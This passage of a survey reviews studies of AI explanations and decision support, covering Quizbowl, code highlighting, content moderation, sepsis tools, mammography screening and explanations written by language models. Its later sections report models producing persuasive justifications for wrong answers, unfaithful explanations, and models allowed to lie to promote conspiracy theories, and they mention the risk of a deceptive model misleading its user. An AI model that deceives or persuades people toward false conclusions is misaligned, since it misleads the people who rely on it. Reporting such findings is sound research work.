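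*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) defines a system as transparent to a role if people in that role are given enough access to answer their legitimate questions. It compares a hiring process before AI was added with three versions that use AI. In all four, candidates could find out whether they were hired and at what step they were eliminated. Before AI, they could also learn how the criteria had affected their result by asking someone else in the process. In two of the three AI versions, they could get only a partial answer about the criteria.

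Some of the obstacles had little to do with the model. In one version, the organisation had an undisclosed fallback in which people processed applications, so a candidate could receive a flawless SHAP chart and still not know whether the model had decided her case. Informal note-taking about meetings and decisions had caused gaps even before the AI was introduced.

### Quizbowl: what helps experts and novices

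To find out what helps people, researchers have to watch them perform a task, because surveys and laws establish only what people want or are owed. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) studied people playing Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time. The clues start out obscure and become easier. A player can interrupt, or buzz, at any point, and earns ten points for a right answer but loses five for a wrong one. She therefore has to judge whether she knows enough to answer, as well as what the answer is.

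The model searched Wikipedia and earlier Quizbowl questions for the text most like the current question, and answered with whatever that text was about. It gave more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. Players could receive three kinds of help, which the program updated every four words:

- Guesses: the model's top ten answers, with a score for each.
- Evidence: extracts from the texts that best matched the question.
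- Highlights: the words in the question that had produced the match. When the evidence was visible too, the program also highlighted the matching words there.

The researchers could switch each kind of help on or off, which gave eight combinations, including no help. For each question, the program picked a combination at random, with higher odds for those the player had seen less often, so the researchers could compare each player's answers across combinations. The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who gave 1,983 answers while competing with one another, and 30 crowd workers, who gave 600 answers playing alone. All 160 questions were new.

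Feng and Boyd-Graber used a regression to estimate how each kind of help affected whether a player answered correctly, controlling for the player, the question, how much of the question the player had seen and, for experts, the strength of the competition. On its own, highlighting helped experts most, while evidence helped novices most. Experts gained something extra from seeing highlights and evidence together, but novices didn't. Novices also did worse with guesses and evidence combined than the separate effects of the two would suggest.

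Here the model's highlights did help the people who knew most about the task, probably because this model relied on the same information a good player needs. In a question about an essay, the program highlighted "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War", which point to Henry David Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*. An expert who notices these words may remember the rest. A novice who has never heard of Thoreau's tax protest gains little from them, but she could find his name in the evidence.

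Twelve experts answered that question. The three who saw the evidence and answered correctly all did so before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the evidence answered correctly before 72% had appeared. The evidence was a faithful explanation, since it had produced the model's answer, but it was also a relevant passage about Thoreau, which a search engine could have returned without answering the question.

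Relevant evidence did not always persuade people. For a question about Copernicus, the program retrieved a sentence saying that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". The sentence supported the model's correct guess, because the question described a book with a preface by someone else. Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that the word "not" confused them.

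Novices also seemed to trust the model too much. Without help, they buzzed much later than experts, but with help they buzzed at about the same point and were less accurate. The experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. Impatience may also have contributed to the novices' behaviour. They had no opponents, so answering early earned them no extra points, but it let them finish sooner.

The rankings are less certain than they may sound. The novices gave 600 answers, or about 75 per combination. If they got half of them right, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight percentage points between two combinations. The experts gave about 248 answers per combination, which reduces the typical gap to between four and five points. The experiment also had no group with random highlights, so part of the benefit may have come from emphasis of any kind, as it apparently did with the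 hotel reviews.

### Letting an algorithm choose the help

If different players benefit from different help, a program might learn what to show each of them. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested this with a newer model based on BERT, a neural network for language. Players now always saw the model's best guess, so any differences between groups would come from the additional help. A feature attribution method produced the highlights, which the program could turn on separately for the question and the evidence. The program could also show a list of alternative answers.

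They added a feature called Autopilot, which advised the player to buzz when the model's confidence in its top answer exceeded its confidence in the next by more than 0.05. There were 20 possible combinations of help.

The researchers scored players by expected wins, a measure that gives more credit for earlier correct answers because a player who answers earlier is more likely to beat an opponent. A correct answer halfway through a question is worth 0.3, six times the 0.05 for one at the very end.

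The program that chose the help had to solve a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. It could keep using the combination that had worked best so far, or try another that might turn out to be better. It used an algorithm called LinUCB, which in its standard form picks the combination

$$c_t = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\;\Bigl[\hat\theta^{\top}x_{t,c} + \alpha\sqrt{x_{t,c}^{\top}A^{-1}x_{t,c}}\Bigr]$$

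Here $x_{t,c}$ is a list of numbers describing question $t$, the player and combination $c$. It includes the model's confidence, the player's accuracy so far, how early she usually buzzes, and how much of the text would be highlighted. The weights $\hat\theta$ come from earlier results, so the first term is the predicted score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A$ summarises the combinations already tried, and the bonus is larger for combinations unlike them. A larger $\alpha$ makes the program favour unfamiliar combinations more strongly.

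Suppose the program predicts a score of 0.20 for highlights, which it has often tried, and 0.17 for evidence, which it has rarely tried. Adding bonuses of 0.02 and 0.08 gives totals of 0.22 and 0.25, so the program shows the evidence. After the player answers, the program updates its weights, and the bonus for evidence shrinks. If evidence keeps scoring 0.17, the program will eventually favour highlights.

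Twenty crowd workers played 60 questions each on their own, and 20 experts played a tournament of 144 questions. The researchers compared the following conditions:

| Condition | What the player saw besides the model's guess |
|---|---|
| None (crowd workers only) | Nothing |
| Everything | All the kinds of help |
| Autopilot | Advice on when to buzz |
| Random | A new random combination for each question |
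| Selective | The combination that the algorithm chose |
| AI only | No human player; the program followed Autopilot |

In both groups, players with selective help scored higher than players in any other condition. The experts with selective help also beat the AI playing alone. Crowd workers with no extra help did much worse than the AI, while those with selective help roughly matched it and did only slightly better than those who were shown everything. Varying the display can't by itself account for these results, because the random condition also varied it and players in that condition scored lower.

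Players given only Autopilot's advice scored lower than the AI did by always following that advice, so they weren't simply obeying it. The experts with selective help beat the AI, but it's less clear whether they achieved complementary performance. That would also require beating experts on their own, and no group of experts played without help.

Over the tournament, the algorithm came to rank highlights on the question first, evidence second, and the list of alternatives third. This matched their order of usefulness in the 2019 experiment, although the algorithm learned it only from the players' results. For about the first 60 questions, it preferred the alternatives, perhaps because they are the easiest to understand at first. The crowd workers stopped at 60 questions, which may be one reason selective help did little more for them than showing everything.

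That ranking also raises a doubt about whether personalisation is needed. If the algorithm mostly learned that highlights help experts and that too much on the screen gets in the way, a designer could give every expert the same simple display and keep most of the benefit. The 2022 experiment had no condition that showed highlights alone throughout, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting to each player and question rather than from finding a good display for the whole group.

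The samples were small. If the researchers divided the crowd workers evenly among the five conditions with human players, each had only about four, so one unusually good player could noticeably raise a group's average. Feng and Boyd-Graber also wanted to train one algorithm on both experts and crowd workers, to see whether it would learn to treat them differently, but the game was too hard for crowd workers to compete with experts. The 2019 comparison therefore remains the best evidence that the two groups need different help.

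Quizbowl may also be unusually well suited to explanations, because people and the model have different knowledge and a player can often recognise the right answer once she sees a supporting passage.

### One record or several explanations?

If different readers get different explanations, the explanations may conflict. A lender could tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low, and tell a regulator that the model relied mainly on missed payments. Both statements might be defensible summaries of the same calculation, but the applicant would contest the finding about her income instead of the missed payments. A dishonest lender could give each audience the explanation it was least likely to challenge.

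*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, proposes keeping one record of a decision that can answer several people's questions. The paper starts with a developer and a regulator who read the same feature attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. Proving the plot faithful wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about whether it answers their questions. An older philosophical theory, the deductive-nomological account, treats an explanation as a deduction of the event from general laws and particular facts. The paper finds the same difficulty there, since a deduction can be sound without answering the question someone asked.

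The paper calls the property it proposes "hospitality". In a hospitable record, each legitimate question about a case has its own marked answer, and all the answers come from the same decision. The record shows where the answers differ instead of merging them into one verdict. In the lender's case, the applicant might read that an extra €200 a month in income would have got her the loan, while the regulator might read that missed payments lowered her score the most. Anyone who saw both answers could understand that they address different questions, and could check each against the same data.

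This is a good reason to keep a common record, especially when people may later dispute a decision, but a weaker reason to show everybody the same thing. In the 2022 Quizbowl experiment, experts did better with a selection than with everything, and a doctor in an emergency department has even less time to search for the entry she needs. Some readers also have no right to see the whole record, which may contain trade secrets or other people's data. An organisation could keep a single record and give each reader a different view of it, as long as every statement in a view links back to the record.

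Readers also can't answer every legitimate question from a record of one decision. An auditor who suspects that a lender discriminates against women has to compare many applications, because one woman's rejection, however well documented, doesn't show how the lender treats similar men. And a record of what led to the model's score wouldn't give the doctor an earlier film that the network never received.

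## What happens when help is aimed at the user's task instead of the model?

A designer can predict what people will have to do next and build the help around that, instead of explaining the model to them. The most direct test of this idea is an experiment in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave three short Python tasks each to 30 employees of a technology company, all with some Python experience. Each task came with a flawed solution written by Codex, an early code-writing model, and the programmer had ten minutes to fix it.

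### Two ways to highlight code

Each programmer saw one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the parts to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on the parts a programmer would probably change.

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate before choosing one. The probability highlights marked the tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. They accurately showed the model's uncertainty but were not a full explanation, because they didn't show what had led to each choice.

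For the edit highlights, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same solutions, six per task, and recorded which tokens they changed. They estimated the chance that a token needed editing as the share of the six who had edited it, and highlighted every token that at least four had edited. They set the two methods' thresholds so that both highlighted almost the same amount of text, about 200 characters across the three tasks.

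One task was to convert numbers to base 7, and Codex's solution added an unwanted zero to every answer. The edit highlights marked only that zero, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

| | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
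| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| People who ranked the tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The probability highlights were no better than no highlights on any of these measures, apart from a drop in characters added that could be due to chance. People worked faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights (p = 0.003). The evidence that edit highlights are better than no highlights is weaker. People typed significantly less with them, but the difference in time was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), and the difference in tests passed could be due to chance. The usefulness score of 3.9 is roughly neutral, and the programmers seem to have ranked the tools mostly by how good the code was.

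Codex's probabilities were a poor guide to errors because a token can be unlikely without being wrong. When a program needs a new variable, dozens of names would work, so each has a low probability. A model can also be confident about a mistake.

The edit highlights made programmers more likely to change the marked tokens, which they changed 65% of the time with the highlights and 47% of the time without them. For the probability highlights, the figures were 26% and 23%. The location of the highlights mattered here, whereas the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment appeared to work just by being there.

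However, this was close to a best case for the edit highlights. They came from the edits of six programmers who had already corrected the same solutions, so they weren't predictions about new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a general version on the edits that coding tools already record, but they didn't build one. Codex dates from before 2023 and is long obsolete. Current models make different mistakes, which may be harder for programmers to notice and therefore harder for a general version to learn from their edits.

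### Help that fits the case

A description of the task can be as useless as a description of the model if it isn't specific enough. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judged whether posts broke the platform's rules on hate speech. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the text of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with the relevant phrases highlighted. Labels connected each highlighted phrase to the policy, for example by marking one as the target and another as a dehumanising comparison.

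Moderators averaged about 18 seconds per post. Seeing the rule didn't change their speed, but the labeled phrases saved them 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Over 1,000 posts, which would take about five hours, that saves 22 minutes. Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly.

The moderators already knew the rules, so they learned nothing new from seeing one quoted. In a survey afterwards, 12% said they had ignored the rule text and another 80% said they had looked at it only when in doubt. By contrast, 60% said they had used the labeled phrases consistently. Moderators have to find the offending phrase in every post, and the labels did part of that work.

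Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the labeled phrases, 13 didn't change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all started the experiment with the labeled phrases, so they may have been slow because the posts were unfamiliar.

Calabrese and colleagues call both kinds of help explanations, but neither describes how a model reached its verdict. People wrote the labels, and the researchers made 10% of the posts harmless and gave another 10% a wrong explanation to imitate a model that makes some errors. The best available model for producing such labels scored only 53% on a standard accuracy measure, so the time saved is what a much better model might have achieved.

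### Help before the final decision

In the moderation experiment, the help served a single judgement. Many decisions take several steps, and a person may want help with an earlier step. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. All six ignored a module in their hospital's record system that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and sent an alert when the risk was high.

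The clinicians complained that the alerts were often wrong and often late. One physician said that staff who waited for them would be three to four hours behind. Even a correct alert addressed only the final diagnosis. Before that, a clinician has to suspect sepsis, decide which laboratory tests to order, and revise her suspicions when the results arrive. Another physician said the risk score "has not proved helpful to what we do next".

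The researchers then built a prototype, SepsisLab, to help with these earlier steps. It predicts how a patient's risk will develop over the next four hours, shows how uncertain that prediction is, and recommends tests that would make it less uncertain. To choose them, the program fills in the missing test results with plausible values many times and measures how widely its predictions vary. Call this spread $U$. For each missing test $i$, it then tries $K = 500$ possible results and measures the spread $U_{i,k}$ that would remain after each one. It recommends the test with the largest average reduction:

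$$i^{*} = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\;\Bigl[\,U - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{i,k}\Bigr]$$

On old hospital records, this worked well for the model. Without laboratory results, the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk than one who didn't 79% of the time. With all the results, that rose to 90%. With only the tests the program chose, which made up 9.6% of the results, it was 89%.

The test that most reduces the model's uncertainty may not be the one the doctor needs, though. Suppose a patient's risk is 30% and the doctor will give antibiotics if it is above 20%. Test A is equally likely to move the risk to 10% or to 50%. Test B has a 90% chance of moving it to 23% and a 10% chance of moving it to 93%. Test B reduces the model's uncertainty slightly more, since the standard deviation of the risk after the test is 21 points, compared with 20 for test A. But the doctor will give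 antibiotics whatever the result of test B, while test A has an even chance of changing her decision. SepsisLab's formula doesn't account for the treatment decision, so it could rank test B first. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it measures how much a test would reduce uncertainty but not the value of the information.

The same six clinicians tried SepsisLab on the records of ten past patients and liked it, especially the recommended tests. Their approval is weak evidence that the tool helps, because the researchers had designed it around these clinicians' complaints and didn't measure whether it improved their diagnoses.

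The interviews also suggest that some clinicians want explanations. Four of the six complained that the old risk score was hard to interpret, and one said that more accurate predictions wouldn't help without more explanation. The old module listed how much each factor had contributed to the score, but the list was so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it.

### Which information changes a doctor's reasoning?

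Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked more closely at how doctors use different pieces of information. They treat a display as a set of separate cues, each of which may affect a different step of the decision. After observing six intensive-care teams, they asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while choosing treatments for four real but difficult sepsis patients. Each physician had a different AI display for each of three patients and no AI for the other.

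A model found past patients who resembled the current one, and the displays drew eight kinds of cue from their records.

| Cue | What physicians did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could observe |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at their assessment |
| Risk score | Gathered more information if it was moderate; felt surer of their plan if it was high or low |
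| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between plans they were already considering |
| How often other doctors chose a treatment | Felt reassured, or had second thoughts if few had chosen it |
| Whether other doctors agreed | Followed the majority, or accepted that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a treatment | Considered it |
| Recommended treatment | Accepted, adapted or rejected it |

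The difference between typical and unusual features fits the case for aiming help at the user's task. A list of typical features resembles an ordinary feature explanation and mostly confirms what a doctor can see, while an unusual feature may be something the doctor has missed. For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but according to the notes, her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence, concluded that the disease had resolved, and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. Still, only about a dozen decisions involved either cue, so typical features could have had an effect that the researchers missed.

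Just mentioning a treatment could have a large effect. For another patient, 19 physicians saw a display that mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Twelve of them considered using diuretics, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because the study didn't measure the quality of decisions, and its summary of what the patient's own doctors decided doesn't include diuretics. A display that mentioned a worse treatment might have influenced physicians just as much.

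Sivaraman and colleagues use the idea of cues to reconcile two experiments with conflicting results on explanations. Similar examples, shown with their true labels, worked better than feature attributions in the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues. In a later experiment on chest X-rays, feature explanations did better, but they directed readers to one region of the image. What people could learn from each display may have mattered more than the type of explanation. This account is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. They suggest testing such accounts by removing one cue at a time from the same display.

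### Mammography: help built into the workflow

The studies so far have been small, and none measured what happened to patients. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening measured this in 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

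*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, summarises an earlier analysis that gives the number of cancers found at screening.

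| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading. That would cut the number of readings per mammogram from two to about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

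The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. A reduction would matter because screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm. If the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the interval rate should fall. The position paper argues that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive, which suggests a real benefit.

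MASAI is strong evidence that a model can help people without explaining itself, as long as its designers choose carefully where the output enters people's work. The trial can't show that this kind of help is better than explanations, because no group received explanations. It also can't show whether radiologists found more cancers because the software pointed to suspicious areas, because a high score made them look harder, or because they had fewer mammograms to read.

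Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the software's results from the radiologists. A mammogram that the software scored highly enough went to a meeting where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, even if both readers had cleared it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, adding this third reader improved on conventional reading. The software helped by selecting cases for discussion, and the readers had none of its results to interpret while they examined the image.

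### The cost to whatever is not marked

Mammography also has a long record of disappointing assistance. Before modern AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on the image. US clinics used it for more than 70% of screening exams, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*. The same paper describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found that CAD brought no benefit and that radiologists detected a significantly smaller share of cancers when they used it.

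One possible reason is that marks draw attention away from everything else. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that readers miss more cancers when CAD fails to mark them, and that conspicuous marks on the image may make this worse. Suppose CAD marks a share $q$ of cancers. If the marks raise the chance of finding a marked cancer by $g$ and lower the chance of finding an unmarked one by $c$, the overall change is

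$$qg - (1-q)c$$

If marking a cancer raises the radiologist's chance of detecting it by 10 percentage points ($g$) and leaving it unmarked lowers that chance by 20 ($c$), a tool that marks 80% of cancers raises overall detection by four points. A tool that marks half lowers it by five. Even with the better tool, patients whose cancers it tends to miss would be worse off than if the radiologist had worked without it.

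Old CAD systems also marked many things that weren't cancer. In one study cited by *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The marks that did change decisions sometimes only made radiologists more cautious. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, gave radiologists earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had gone undetected. For cancers that had left only minimal signs, CAD raised detection from 22.3% to 30.7%, but also raised the share of healthy women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. The paper concludes that recalling 20–25% of the cases at random would have done almost as well for these cancers. The marks were more useful for cancers with clearer signs.

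MASAI shows that these failures aren't inevitable. Its software also helped with detection, and screening found a larger share of cancers overall. Some unmarked cancers may still have received less attention, but if so, the gains elsewhere outweighed the loss.

The code experiment gives no sign that edit highlights led programmers to neglect unmarked code. Programmers with highlights changed 13% of the unmarked tokens, while those without highlights changed 21% of all tokens. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes the tokens that most needed changing. The published averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of tokens, and that programmers without highlights changed about 13% of the remaining tokens. This estimate is rough because the tasks were not spread evenly across the conditions.

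Highlights can't mark code that is missing. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass the automatic tests, but the program still failed in a special case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted this incomplete answer, as did three of the ten with probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. The edit highlights didn't clearly make the mistake more common. Among the people who made it, those with edit highlights took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those with no highlights. With so few people, this only hints that the edit highlights made them stop checking too early.

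People may miss less if they see the marks later. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall when they searched the image before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start, with no more false alarms. Letting people decide whether to see the marks worked less well, because few chose to. The physicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues also wanted to form their own impression before a display pointed out unusual features. However, searching first takes time, so a moderator would save less time than if the phrases were marked at once.

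### When the tool is wrong about what the user needs

A program can't observe a need directly, so designers have to choose something measurable to represent it. For code, the designers used other programmers' edits. Programmers don't edit mistakes that are too subtle for them to notice, so the highlights will miss the mistakes that people most need help finding. Edits can also reflect taste, such as a preference for different variable names, and highlighting those edits would send people to code that already works.

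The same problem affects cues about what other doctors did. Common practice is often a sensible guide, but displaying it will also spread common mistakes. Several experienced clinicians told Sivaraman et al. that they and their colleagues made different decisions about fluids. One said there was no evidence for much of what the unit did, so what most doctors in such a unit do may only reflect habit.

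Needs also vary between people with the same job. One physician thought the risk of death was the right thing to predict for these patients, while another thought mostly about how to get them off the drugs supporting their blood pressure. The Quizbowl program was meant to handle such differences by choosing help for each player, and it could learn from the result of every question. In intensive care, however, the result may take days to appear and may depend on many other decisions.

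A user may also find it hard to tell when the tool's help doesn't fit her need. Programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they didn't know whether to delete a highlighted token, replace it or add something next to it, and many asked for reasons. A correct written rationale might help, but even a plain note that four of six programmers had changed the token would let a user judge how much weight to give the highlight and see that unhighlighted code could still be wrong.

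## Do explanations written by language models solve the problem?

A programmer who doesn't know whether to delete or replace a highlighted token could ask a language model. The model could explain what is wrong with the token and, if the programmer proposed a fix, point out a case that the fix would still get wrong. A saliency map can't answer questions or adapt to its reader, such as a nurse who has only two minutes.

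A written explanation can also discuss the patient, compare an earlier film or suggest what to check next, instead of describing the model. A person can therefore ask for what she needs, even when that differs from what matters to the model. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a language model can write an equally helpful-looking explanation for a wrong answer.

### Explanation as a conversation

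Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose building on this ability to converse. In agentic interpretability, a model proactively helps a person understand it. Whereas a feature attribution looks the same to every reader, the model estimates over several turns of conversation what she knows and what confuses her, and uses that estimate to choose what to explain next. She in turn comes to understand the model better.

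One example builds on a study in which grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. A conversational version of the program might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then give her puzzles slightly beyond her ability and answer her questions about them.

Understanding the model helps the chess player because he can use the model's concept to win games. When understanding the model doesn't help a person with her task, a model that can find out what she knows and adapt to it could still help her.

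Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples but no experiment. They expect evaluation to be difficult because each person's replies shape the explanation she gets. They suggest testing whether she can predict what the model will do in new cases or gets better at her task, for example by raising her chess rating. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could mislead her, so other methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain its own behavior, much as native speakers use grammar correctly without being able to state the rules.

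In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help in June 2024. They then tried the same questions again with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three they went from wrong to right, but in two of those ChatGPT had simply got the answer right on the second attempt. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

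The extra conversation increased people's confidence more than their accuracy. But this wasn't a test of agentic interpretability, because ChatGPT made no special effort to work out what each person understood. Its first answer had also been right in 34 of the original 48 cases, which left few mistakes to correct.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

In the main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer to a question was right, and why the wrong answer was right. They showed the responses to 308 people, who rated how well each one justified its answer from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.52 for explanations of right answers and 5.51 for explanations of wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people couldn't answer, so participants had little to judge by except the writing.

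These explanations can't describe how the model reached its answer, because the researchers had chosen the answer for it. People don't usually give a model the answer they want explained, but the researchers found the texts similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they asked only the question. Nine of the 16 people in the smaller study nevertheless believed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it reached its answers. Some believed this because ChatGPT cited sources, others because it wrote out its steps.

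The paper cites several studies which found that language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their answers. How often this happens is hard to measure because researchers are still testing whether measures of faithfulness are reliable, as Sun does for chain-of-thought reasoning.

An unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision if the reader can check it, as she can with the route drawn through Fok and Weld's maze. If she can't check it, it may mainly persuade her. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely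 persuasive explanation.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

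Nobody can check from a student's study hours and absences whether she passed, so the explanation may give sensible reasons for a wrong prediction. But the written explanations that helped in the study by Cohen and colleagues were ones readers could check.

Conversation can make a false claim more persuasive too. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated the model more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy. Still, arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed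 the effect of arguing for one. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to mislead anyone, but users still can't conclude that a model is right because the conversation feels helpful and responsive.

### Explanations or sources?

An obvious way to check an explanation is to compare it with a source. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations and sources as aids to fact-checking. They gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, half of them false, from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten relevant passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT wrote from the same passages. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and a fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation.

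People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But explanations no longer look clearly better when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
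|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of this harm, but also most of the benefit of explanations when ChatGPT was right. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't make people significantly more accurate than either one alone.

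The model was GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time. If people behaved the same way with other models, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models probably exceed that on claims like these. But people who read the explanations were slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 itself, so they would have done better to copy its verdicts. With a better model, the main reason to involve a person is to catch the remaining errors, and explanations made people worse at that.

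The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* used links to web pages as the sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional model that was wrong half the time.

| Shown with the model's answer | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
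| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A designer who plans to show an explanation should therefore add sources. Whether to add an explanation to sources is a harder choice. Taken at face value, these figures mean that doing so raises average accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, but it also makes the model's errors harder to catch.

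Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. People who open links may be more careful anyway, which could explain some of the difference, and even they were usually misled.

Some explanations contradicted themselves. One response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People correctly rejected wrong answers 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 17% when it didn't. In the fact-checking study, Si and colleagues found that contradictions were the most common reason people gave for resisting a wrong explanation. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so readers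 could lose one of their best clues.

When a question contains the relevant facts, a model can point to them. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag the key facts in a question and the parts of the answer that used them, so users saw matching coloured highlights. One maths problem is to find the largest value of a product, given that three of its factors are zero. The highlights help a reader quickly see whether the answer took the zeros into account.

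The highlights cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 seconds to 47 and made them better at recognising right answers, but also more likely to accept wrong ones. A highlight can show that a number came from the question, but the model may still have used it incorrectly.

### What happens when people do read the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach by letting 208 participants open two documents in the same window as each claim. The model gave a verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

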